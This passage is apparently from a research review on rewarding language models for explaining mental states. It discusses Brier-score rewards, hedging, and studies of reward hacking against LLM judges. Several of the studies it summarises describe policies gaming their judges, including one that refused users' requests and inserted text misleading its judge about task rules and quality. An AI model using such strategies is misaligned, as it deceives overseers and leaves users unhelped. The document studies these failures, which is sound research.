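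The scoring rule doesn't always favor hedging. In the earlier example, the evidence made it 93% likely that the mother had missed the shout. The expected loss would be about 0.13 for an answer that stated the exact probabilities, 0.14 for one that gave the missed shout as certain, and 0.67 for one that called all three explanations equally likely. When the evidence is that strong, a judge is right to mark down a vague answer.

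### Rewarding stated probabilities

Several research groups have used the Brier score in training, mostly for questions with known answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) has the model give one answer with a stated confidence p. The reward is 2p − p² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong, which equals 1 point for a correct answer minus the squared error in the stated confidence. If the model names an intention that is 60% likely, it gets 0.36 on average by stating 60% and only 0.20 by stating 100%.

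Without the point for being correct, the reward would be only the squared error, and a model could get a perfect score by naming a false intention and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that it can happen with practical datasets. Under the combined reward, the false answer would earn 0, less than the 0.36 for an honest attempt.

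*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that the ordinary reward for correct answers made models' stated confidence less accurate, while adding a Brier term to the reward made it more accurate. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained with such a term still mostly state a few high confidence values and struggle to lower their confidence on hard questions.

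For explanations of mental states, such a reward works only if someone knows what the agent intended. The explanation also has to include a numerical probability, because "probably" could mean 60% or 90%.

### How often models hedge

A penalty for hedging matters more if models hedge often. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) measures how often answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 contained uncertainty markers such as "maybe". Each model took tests of social understanding ten times, in English and German. Two people graded every answer and recorded separately whether it contained a marker. The table gives the share of answers with a marker, calculated from the reported averages.

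| Model and language | Faux Pas Test | Story Comprehension Test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, English | 30% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, German | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-4, English | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4, German | 42% | 27% |

The Faux Pas Test is about remarks that accidentally offend someone, and the Story Comprehension Test asks why a character said or did something. In an earlier study of the Story Comprehension Test by the same research group, about 6% of people's answers contained a hedging marker. The models hedged much more often, even though their prompts asked for a single most likely answer.

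The models' answers date from November 2023, and current models may hedge less or more. They do better on similar tests. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 answered and justified every Strange Stories question correctly.

Holl-Etten and colleagues see frequent hedging as a drawback in a tool for autistic people, who they say benefit most from clear answers. That is a good reason to prefer firm wording when the evidence is strong, but when the evidence is weak, a confident misreading could do more harm than a "maybe". They also point out that the hedges may be a stylistic habit rather than a sign of real uncertainty, in which case a judge shouldn't reward them either.

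Their results include an example of how much a penalty for hedging could lower a score. GPT-4 hedged in seven of its ten German answers about one irony story, and the human raters gave all ten full marks, for a total of 20 points. A judge that gave half marks to every hedged answer would have given them a total of 13.

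## What does a model learn when a judge is its reward?

When a judge's grades serve as the reward, its mistakes affect the answers it grades later. If the judge accepts an unfounded explanation, the update makes the policy more likely to write similar ones, which gives the judge more chances to repeat the mistake.

Suppose a policy explains stories harder than the toy-shop one. At first, 1% of its explanations rest on an invented motive, and the judge accepts 60% of those. Of the rest, 20% are sound, and the judge accepts exactly the sound ones. Training favours explanations with invented motives because the judge accepts them three times as often as the others. The example assumes that each round of training raises the odds of such an explanation by half.

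| Rounds | Invented motives | Judge accepts | Sound explanations | Judge's verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 20% | 99% |
| 5 | 7% | 23% | 19% | 96% |
| 10 | 37% | 35% | 13% | 78% |
| 15 | 82% | 53% | 4% | 51% |
| 20 | 97% | 59% | 1% | 42% |

The judge stays the same throughout, but its accuracy falls from 99% to 42% because the policy increasingly writes the kinds of answers the judge misgrades. A developer who looked only at the grades would see them nearly triple.

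Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but the policy gets no better at what the reward was meant to measure. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts.

### Judge errors during real training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this growth on medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three newer models graded the same answers, but their grades did not affect training.

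Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three outside models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

In training with the weak judge, the training grades rose sharply while the outside grades levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine. On a separate health benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

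Part of the rise could have occurred even if the policy exploited nothing. As a policy improves, it runs out of easy criteria, so a larger share of its new credits might be mistakes. But the same should have happened with the strong judge, where the share did not rise.

About a third of the wrong credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. In another third, the judge credited the answer with something it had not stated. In the toy-shop example, such a judge might read "because the cars were sold out", assume the writer understood the mother's belief, and give full marks. A policy trained on those marks could learn to leave beliefs out of its explanations, which is a different fault from inventing motives.

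Even training with the strong judge did not guarantee better answers. Strong models preferred the trained policy when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original policy when they graded without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A rubric that lists only what an explanation must mention could have the same effect on mental-state explanations, because answer C, which invents shame and fear, would score the same as answer A.

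*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also compares the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family. The training judge's score kept rising, while the stronger judge's score rose and then fell, by 22 points on one benchmark of research questions. The paper argues that a mere difference in scoring preferences would have shifted one curve by a constant, not bent it downwards. This argument is good but incomplete, because a judge that scores long answers lower, for example, would give a policy lower and lower scores if its answers kept getting longer.

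### Habits that accompany good answers

Real judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted biases one at a time. They added half a point to a judge's ordinary grade whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a particular layout or self-praise. Because they recorded the ordinary grade separately, they could see when the policy began to gain the bonus while lowering its ordinary grade.

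Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in eight settings, with four biases on each of two datasets. Reward hacking appeared in six settings, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. The timing varied with how often the feature favored by the bias accompanied good answers early in training. The researchers measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones.

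| Bonus, on instruction-following tasks | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for the answer itself | 0.53 | 478 |
| Particular layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |

The three runs on health questions followed the same order. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule. The proposed explanation is that if good answers often contain the feature, training reinforces it along with them, and the policy soon produces it often enough to receive the bonus.

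Training with the bonus for self-praise could leave the model worse than it was before training. On the health benchmark, it scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary grade, and 36.1 after training with the bonus.

If the finding carries over, a policy could easily pick up the habit of stating a motive. Explanations usually need to mention a mental state to get full marks, so good ones mention one more often than bad ones, and training would at first reinforce the habit for that reason. But a judge that gives credit for any plausible motive would keep rewarding the habit even when the motive is unfounded.

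Policies also exploit biases that nobody planted. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy got favorable ratings from a small judge by writing overlong replies full of needless affirmation, which were less effective on a stronger model. Replacing the judge with a fixed rule does not remove every shortcut either. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found that a model trained with verifiable rewards learned quirks of its dataset.

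### When the second judge is deceived too

All these experiments rely on a better judge to reveal the policy's mistakes. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how that can fail in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They defined a good answer as one that GPT-OSS-120B, their gold-standard judge, scored highly on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate its scores on about 164,000 answers to general requests.

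Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned from the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores, then trained further with a reward for giving scores close to the gold standard's.

Liu and colleagues used the judges to train three small policies, from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, for up to 1,200 steps. Periodically, both the training judge and the gold standard graded the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

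Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold-standard scores collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and let the gold-standard score peak higher, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original model, a common safeguard, also failed to prevent the collapse at every strength tested.

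Judging by the scores alone, training with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges appeared to work. The resulting policies scored highly with both graders, and their gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy declined the user's request and added text that misled the judge about what the task allowed and how good the response was. The gold standard's instructions already warned against answers crafted to win high scores, and several stronger warnings did not help.

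The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The Llama policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, placing it above several much stronger models of the time, but it scored only 39% on the harder technical questions. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, used a similar strategy and scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the technical questions.

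GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B are now old, and newer judges may be harder to deceive. But the policies were also weak, and an 8-billion-parameter model still found a strategy that deceived two much stronger judges. The outside models that Mahmoud and colleagues used could also have shared such blind spots, though they did disagree with the weak training judge.

Nobody has tested whether a policy that explains mental states would find a similar strategy. A short answer about Leo's mother has less room for text aimed at the judge than an answer to an open-ended request, but Social-R1 allows much longer reasoning, which has plenty of room for it.

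### Agreement before training

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each judge agreed with the gold standard on 738 answers. The table compares this agreement with how the policies' gold-standard scores later changed.

| Training judge | Alpha | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Collapsed |
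| 8B, reasoning | 0.893 | Rose |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 0.860 | Collapsed |
| 8B, shorter reasoning | 0.860 | Mixed |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.859 | Rose |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on scores | 0.851 | Collapsed |

Training with the highest-agreement judge led to a collapse, while training with one of the lowest-agreement judges led to rising scores. The three judges with agreement of about 0.86 led to three different outcomes. A rising score also did not necessarily mean better answers, since the policy whose answers Liu and colleagues inspected had raised its score through deception.

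Agreement failed as a predictor because it measures the judge only on the test answers. Those 738 answers came from models that had never trained against the judge, so they could not include the strategies that a policy would discover after hundreds of training steps.

The 4B and 8B judges that had learned to reason without the gold standard's written reasoning led to the same collapse as the non-reasoning judges. A 1.7B judge that had learned from that reasoning led to a milder decline. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold standard's reasoning is essential. One possible explanation is that a judge trained on this reasoning also learns the gold standard's errors, so both overrate the same answers. If so, the rising scores partly reflect these shared errors.

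The agreement figures for judges of mental-state explanations, such as those in CoMMET and Social-R1, don't show what a policy would write after a thousand training steps with one of these judges as its reward.

### Which flaw does the policy find first?

A judge can have a serious flaw that never matters in training, because a policy can't exploit an answer it never writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer could predict the first flaw that a policy would exploit. Their measure, exposure, combines how often the policy produces a pattern with how often the judge wrongly accepts it:

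exposure = number of answers per step × share with the pattern × false-positive rate for the pattern

It estimates how many wrong answers of that kind will earn a reward in each step at the start of training.

One study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, with rewards from a judge that compared each answer with a reference. It examined 14 kinds of empty answer that fool some judges, such as a lone symbol or a bare claim that the answer is correct. Before training, the model wrote these in only 19 of 174,760 answers, far too few for training to reinforce.

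Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns before the main training. They fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, after replacing some with empty answers that followed the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the amounts rotated between runs so that every pattern appeared at each level. They then measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often each of seven judges accepted it.

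The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs, and it was the one the policy produced most often in only two.

Those 12 runs started from three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. Another six runs are better evidence because each started from a different version, with only two planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure would predict one pattern and one of exposure's two components would predict the other. Exposure predicted correctly in all six runs. The table shows one of them, with 256 answers per step.

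| | Share of answers | Wrongly accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 |
| The opening words of a solution, with nothing after them | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 |

The judge accepted the second pattern more often, but the policy wrote the first nearly four times as often and was exploiting it by step 40. The second had replaced it by the end of the run. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer. Once most answers were a lone symbol, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, and the second pattern's rate was still higher.

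Exposure therefore predicts which errors a policy exploits first, while the judge's false-positive rates have more influence on which errors it ends up exploiting, provided it still produces the alternatives. For mental-state explanations, this would mean that a policy first exploits the unfounded motives it already tends to write, then shifts towards those the judge accepts most often.

The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict which patterns policies would exploit. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, Lyu and colleagues calculated how often each measure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. Exposure did so 97% of the time, the false-positive rate 94%, and a score that treated less accurate judges as riskier only 38%, which is worse than guessing. One judge was 98% accurate, yet policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it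 was built from was 93% accurate, and policies exploited that model in only one of three runs.

### Why only hard questions led to exploitation

The exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time. But the judges accepted the empty answers just as often on easy problems, which the original policy solved about 76% of the time.

The explanation lies in how GRPO calculates the advantage. Suppose the judge gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to the rest, and let q be the share it accepts. The average grade is then q, so an accepted answer scores 1 − q above it. Dividing by the standard deviation for a group of eight gives

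advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The 7 and 8 appear because this version divides by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one in the toy-shop example.

| Share accepted (q) | Accepted answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.81 | −0.31 |
| 0.2 | +1.87 | −0.47 |
| 0.5 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 0.8 | +0.47 | −1.87 |

An accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.8 when the judge accepts 10% of answers, but only about 0.47 when it accepts 80%. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted empty answer therefore got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

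The penalty for rejection matters as well. Suppose a judge accepts an empty answer half the time. On a hard question, where q is 0.2, the answer gains 1.87 when accepted and loses 0.47 when rejected, for an average of +0.70. On an easy question, where q is 0.8, it gains 0.47 or loses 1.87, for an average of −0.70. The same flaw therefore makes empty answers spread on hard questions and die out on easy ones, where a policy does better by solving the problem.

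Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on the hard problems in seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, and no pair showed it only on the easy ones. They drew the hard and easy problems from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause of this difference.

For explanations of mental states, the risk would be greatest on stories that the policy usually gets wrong. A developer may also most want to include these stories, because a policy has little left to learn from questions it already answers well.

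### From empty answers to invented motives

The evidence for exposure comes from one small policy, short training runs and maths problems with whole-number answers. Lyu and colleagues looked only for patterns they already knew about, and they had to plant those patterns themselves. Applying the measure to mental states is an inference. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a policy writes 256 explanations per step, and 20% of them, about 51, contain an unfounded motive. If the judge accepts 30% of these, it rewards about 15 per step. An exposure of 15 is about eight times the lowest exposure at which policies exploited a pattern in the main maths runs, which was 1.92.

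High exposure doesn't guarantee that unfounded motives will spread. One of Lyu and colleagues' predictions failed because the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage. If the judge in this example accepts 20% of all explanations, an unfounded motive has an average advantage of about +0.23, and training should make it more common. If the judge accepts 60%, the average advantage is about −0.57, and training should make it rarer, even though 15 such answers still earn a reward in each step.

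Explanations may contain invented motives without anyone planting them. A maths policy is unlikely to start out answering with a lone symbol, but models already guess at mental states, as Claude Sonnet 4 often did in its notes for Kowalyshyn and Scheutz. Unfounded motives could therefore be common from the start, although how common would vary with the model and the story.

Answer C raises a different problem, because its invented feelings receive the same advantage as the correct explanation before them. Lyu and colleagues counted an answer as empty only if it contained no real mathematical work, so their results can't show how quickly such inventions would increase. The closest evidence is Wang, Hao and colleagues' finding that policies exploit a feature sooner when it accompanies good answers.

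### No direct demonstration

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a judge's grades for mental-state explanations and then shown, with independent checks, that unfounded attributions became more common. The argument that they would become more common relies on evidence from medicine, science, maths and general requests.

Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*. As a baseline for their own method, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on social questions with no answer key, using a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The table gives average scores over three runs.

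| Task | Before training | After training with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Why a person in a video acts as they do | 55.3 | 57.3 |
| Whether a speaker's feelings are positive or negative | 64.9 | 67.4 |
| Whether a remark is humorous | 63.1 | 60.4 |
| Following a user's preferences | 44.7 | 46.7 |

Training on the judge's grades slightly improved the policy on three tasks and made it worse at recognising humour. Training may have reinforced the judge's errors, which could explain that decline, but Ong and colleagues don't report whether the judge's grades rose as the humour score fell. They warn that training a model on its own judgments can entrench its assumptions about what people's behaviour means. The judge also graded only the answers, so the results don't show whether the policy's reasons for them got better or worse.

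Luo and colleagues' training on explanations of emotions and laughter doesn't settle the matter either, because a language model graded the results.

Researchers could test for this problem directly by training a policy on a judge's grades for stories like the toy-shop one and saving copies during training. People who didn't know which copy had written which explanation could then mark each attribution as supported or unfounded. If the share of unfounded attributions rose along with the judge's grades, that would demonstrate the problem. If the share stayed flat or fell, the results from other tasks would not carry over, at least for that judge and those stories.

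## Can an explanation be tested by what the agent does next?

Checking an explanation against the agent's behaviour can replace part of a judge's grading. When the cars are sold out, Leo's mother will probably buy the robot if she wants him to have a present, but she will more likely leave with nothing if she wants to teach him patience. An explanation passes this test if it makes her actual behaviour likely, regardless of how well it reads.

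*MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this test into a training reward. Its policy takes a person's actions as input, proposes several mental states that might explain them, and assigns each a probability. During training, these proposals are scored against the observed actions, and the policy is never given the person's true goal.

### How the reward works

Suppose the policy has seen a series of situations s and actions a. It lists N hypotheses, m₁ to m_N, with probabilities q₁ to q_N that add up to 1. Its reward is

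R = Σ qᵢ × log[P(a | mᵢ, s) × P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The product in brackets comes from Bayes' rule, where P(a | mᵢ, s) is the likelihood of the actions and P(mᵢ) is the prior. The last term, entropy, grows as the policy spreads its probabilities more evenly, so this term discourages the policy from settling on one hypothesis too early.

In a simple grid game, Zhang, Lu and colleagues calculated the likelihood with a planner, a program that works out how someone with a given goal would move, and they gave every goal the same prior. In simulated apartments, they used a large language model with fixed weights, Qwen3-235B, to estimate both the likelihood and the prior. They then used GRPO to train the policy on the resulting rewards.

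In an invented example, the mother has two possible motives for buying the robot. She may want Leo to go home with a present, or she may want him to learn to accept second best. Either motive would lead her to buy it with a probability of 0.5, so the purchase can't show which one she had. But the first motive has a prior of 0.40 and the second has a prior of 0.05. Multiplying each prior by 0.5 gives 0.200 and 0.025, or odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the first. The table shows the reward, calculated with natural logarithms, for four ways of dividing the probability between the two motives.

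| Present | Second best | First term | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −1.61 | 0 | −1.61 |
| 89% | 11% | −1.84 | 0.35 | −1.49 |
| 50% | 50% | −2.65 | 0.69 | −1.96 |
| 0% | 100% | −3.69 | 0 | −3.69 |

With the entropy term, the 8-to-1 split given by Bayes' rule earns the highest reward, whereas without it the policy would do best by claiming to be certain of the likelier motive. Like the Brier score, this reward therefore encourages honest probabilities, and nobody needs to know the true motive to compute it. The probabilities are only as accurate as the scorer's estimates, though. If the scorer rated both motives equally plausible, an even split would earn the most.

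The first motive is preferred only because of the prior, and more behaviour could reverse that. Suppose Leo complains about the robot, and his mother tells him to be glad of what he gets. If that reply has a probability of 0.05 under the first motive and 0.60 under the second, the products become 0.010 and 0.015, and the odds of the first motive against the second shift to 2 to 3.

MindZero's reward covers only actions that the policy has already seen, so the policy can tailor a hypothesis to fit them. For example, Zhang, Lu and colleagues note that a goal that includes every item in the apartment makes almost any action likely. They rely on the prior to penalize such a goal, because it is implausible. A stricter reward would calculate the likelihood only from the agent's next few actions, which would be hidden from the policy.

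### What MindZero achieved

Two of the tests were two-option questions about a person's goals or beliefs. In the other two, the model guessed a simulated person's goal, and a helper program used the guesses to assist that person. The speedup is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus 1.

| Test | Small Qwen model, before training | After training | Best result with a larger model |
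|---|---|---|---|
| Grid questions, accuracy | 37.7% | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Household questions, accuracy | 42.8% | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Grid help, speedup | 1.4% | 23.0% | 1.0% |
| Household help, speedup | 2.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% |

These are large gains, but two of the comparisons favor the method. The untrained models scored below 50% on questions with two options, so some of the improvement may come from correcting a systematic mistake rather than from better reasoning about minds. In the grid help test, only the prompt for the trained models stated that the person always picks up the nearer object first.

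On the household questions, Qwen3-235B, which supplied the rewards, answered only 54.5% correctly itself, while the three small models trained on its estimates reached between 72.7% and 77.8%. Estimating how likely an action is for someone with a given goal may be easier than working out the goal. If so, a scorer will not necessarily make all the same mistakes as the model it trains.

Twelve students then did four household tasks in the simulator. The trained Qwen model sped them up by 19.7% on average, compared with 2.6% for the untrained version, and it did better on every task. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger Google model, sped them up by 23.4%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between Gemini and the trained Qwen model, but the reported standard errors match a calculation across only four tasks, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

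Zhang, Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time and measured the speedup in the household help test. The speedup fell from 19.1% to 5.2% without the entropy term and to 10.3% with a single hypothesis. Removing the prior lowered it only to 17.0%, although they call the prior key to preventing reward hacking. The effect may be small because the required answer format allows only five types of task and a short list of objects and places, so most absurd goals are impossible to state. Free text has no such restrictions, so a likelihood reward for written explanations would depend much more heavily on the prior.

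### Predicting a real reply

What a person says next is also behaviour. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman used it to compare a judge's grade with a likelihood reward in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to continue everyday conversations written by people.

Both methods used the reply that actually came next. In one, an untrained copy of the same model judged how close the policy's reply was in meaning to the real one and how much of the real reply's information it contained. The other had no judge and trained the policy to give the real reply a higher probability. Each method had a version in which the policy wrote out its thoughts first.

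In the likelihood version with thoughts, the policy reads the conversation x and writes a thought z. The thought's reward is

log p(y | x, z)

where y is the real reply. Unlike MindZero's hypotheses, the thought comes before the behaviour that tests it. It is also free text, which makes this design the nearest of the two to a reward for written explanations.

Two people then compared 100 replies from each finished model with the real replies, without knowing which was which, and chose the more appropriate one in each pair. A score of 50% would mean they had no overall preference.

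| Training | Judge's final grade (out of 2) | Average log-probability of the real reply | Preferred to the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, no thoughts | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with thoughts | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood, no thoughts | not reported | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with thoughts | not reported | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's grades rose steadily in training, while people's preference for the replies fell from 36.5% before training to 0% afterwards. Nobody collected human preferences for replies from the copies in between, so the results show that the two measures diverged but not when. The falling log-probabilities are weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning often narrows a model's range of replies, which can make any particular human reply less probable even if the model's own replies are good.

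The judge failed even though it had the real reply as a reference answer. Its criteria rewarded a reply for containing the right information, regardless of whether anyone would phrase it that way. Some policies wrote several alternative replies in brackets, which raised the chance that one would match. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the policy learned other tricks.

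They also wanted to grade how well a reply captured the speaker's intention, but dropped this criterion because the grades of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, had a correlation of only 0.34 with human grades on 50 samples. This is the study's most discouraging result for anyone who wants to grade mental-state explanations, though the sample is small.

The likelihood reward worked much better, but the thoughts may have added little. The difference between 49.75% and 47.25% is about five of 200 human verdicts. The researchers also did not check whether the thoughts described the speaker's mind correctly. A thought such as "People in these conversations usually answer in one short sentence" could help predict a reply as much as an insight into what the speaker wants.

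### Questions with fixed answers

A simpler way to avoid using a judge is to ask where a character will look for an object, or what she believes, and compare the answer with a key. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained five Qwen2.5 models using this comparison as the reward. The training questions had up to three nested beliefs, and one test had four. On that test, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved from 24% to 86%, and the best 7-billion-parameter model improved from 18% to 94.5%. GPT-4o scored 46%.

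Some of the models reached these scores without much visible reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter as its accuracy on Hi-ToM, the benchmark of nested beliefs, rose from 41% to 79%. Models fine-tuned on the answers alone did about as well as those trained with rewards. Lu and colleagues concluded that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without tracking anyone's beliefs step by step.

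In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam looked at whether such gains carry over to other tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on seven combinations of three benchmarks. The table shows the model's accuracy on Hi-ToM before training and after training on questions with one to three nested beliefs.

| Nested beliefs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
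| One | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Two | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Three | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Four | 34.2% | 94.2% |

After training, the model did best on the questions that should be hardest. On OpenToM, a benchmark held out from training, the seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model. On FANToM, a benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, training raised accuracy on two-option questions about false beliefs from 27% to 91.5%. But the gain disappeared when the format changed and the model had to list which characters knew something in the same conversations. It scored 40.9% on those questions, slightly below its 43% before training.

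### A shortcut through four minds

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can do so well on Hi-ToM's hardest questions. One question asks where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. The correct answer is the blue pantry, where the tangerine was when Oliver first left the room, so a model can ignore Chloe, Lily and Avery and still get it right. On questions with three or four nested beliefs, 99% of the correct answers are simply where the object was when the first person named in the question first left.

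Zhong and colleagues then searched eight benchmarks for shortcuts. They asked a strong language model to suggest simple rules for answering the questions, and flagged a benchmark if any rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features, such as an option's length, gave away the answer. Four benchmarks failed, including every one that Lu and colleagues or Sarangi and Salam had trained on. Hi-ToM also accounted for much of Social-R1's improvement, although Wu and colleagues did not train on it.

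For a 7-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering, training on a benchmark with shortcuts had very different effects from training on one where the search found none.

| Trained on | Accuracy on the same benchmark | Accuracy on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM, with shortcuts | 62.0% → 94.3% | Hi-ToM: 43.6% → 35.3% |
| OpenToM, no shortcuts found | 46.4% → 89.1% | ToMATO: 67.5% → 70.4% |

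The second row is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach something that transfers, though the gain is only 2.9 points. Sarangi and Salam did not find such transfer. Accuracy on ExploreToM also rose from 62% to 71% after training on OpenToM, but ExploreToM is one of the benchmarks that a model can partly solve by shortcuts.

A better check was to change a few words in a story so that the correct answer changed, for example by turning "like" into "dislike". On these rewritten OpenToM stories, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the model trained with rewards and by 17.1 points for one fine-tuned on the answers. The reward-trained model therefore relied more on the details that determine the answer.

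Questions about intentions were less open to shortcuts than questions about where someone thinks an object is, which is encouraging for training on motives. But their answers are harder to get right. A program can calculate where Oliver last saw a tangerine, while a person has to decide why Isabella invited Ethan on a trip, and the answer key for that Social-R1 question was probably wrong.

### The right action for the wrong reason

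Checking only whether an answer matches a fixed key doesn't test the explanation, so Wu and colleagues graded the reasoning too. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write an if-then rule before each answer. In one of the stories, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte. While she isn't looking, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. A good rule would be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use the pitcher for the latte.

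The reward is 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for the right format, which requires the word "if" followed by some text. The last two of the three rules below are invented. All three would earn the full 2.5 points if the model then answered that Noor uses the pitcher.

| Rule | Motive or belief | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it | Supported | 2.5 |
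| If Noor wants to play a trick on the customer, she will use the pitcher | Unfounded | 2.5 |
| If Noor is making a latte, she will use the pitcher | None stated | 2.5 |

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that uninformative rules could earn a high reward, and one of their experiments suggests that this happened. They gave the trained models' rules to GPT-4o mini along with the stories. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters usually helped it answer. Rules from the smaller models made it less accurate, even though those models, which wrote their rules before answering, had mostly become better at answering the questions themselves. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, for instance, went from 42% to 82% on ToMi, a benchmark about misplaced objects.

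A model can also make the opposite error, choosing the wrong option after sound reasoning. This accounted for about 15% of the mistakes Zhong and colleagues inspected in their trained model. A reward based on the choice alone would discourage that reasoning. Researchers can detect both errors by scoring the predicted action and the stated motive separately, but they again need a judge to score the motive unless the motive's wording is fixed in advance.

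This limits how much a fixed answer can reduce reward hacking. A wrong answer never earns a reward, so exposure, the rate at which a policy's mistakes earn rewards, is zero for the answers. It can remain high for the explanations, because an unfounded motive earns the full reward whenever the answer given with it is right.

### When the explanation is free text

Unlike an answer key, a likelihood reward scores the motive itself. Nobody appears to have used one to train a model on prose explanations such as answers A and C in the toy-shop example, so what follows is an extrapolation with invented numbers.

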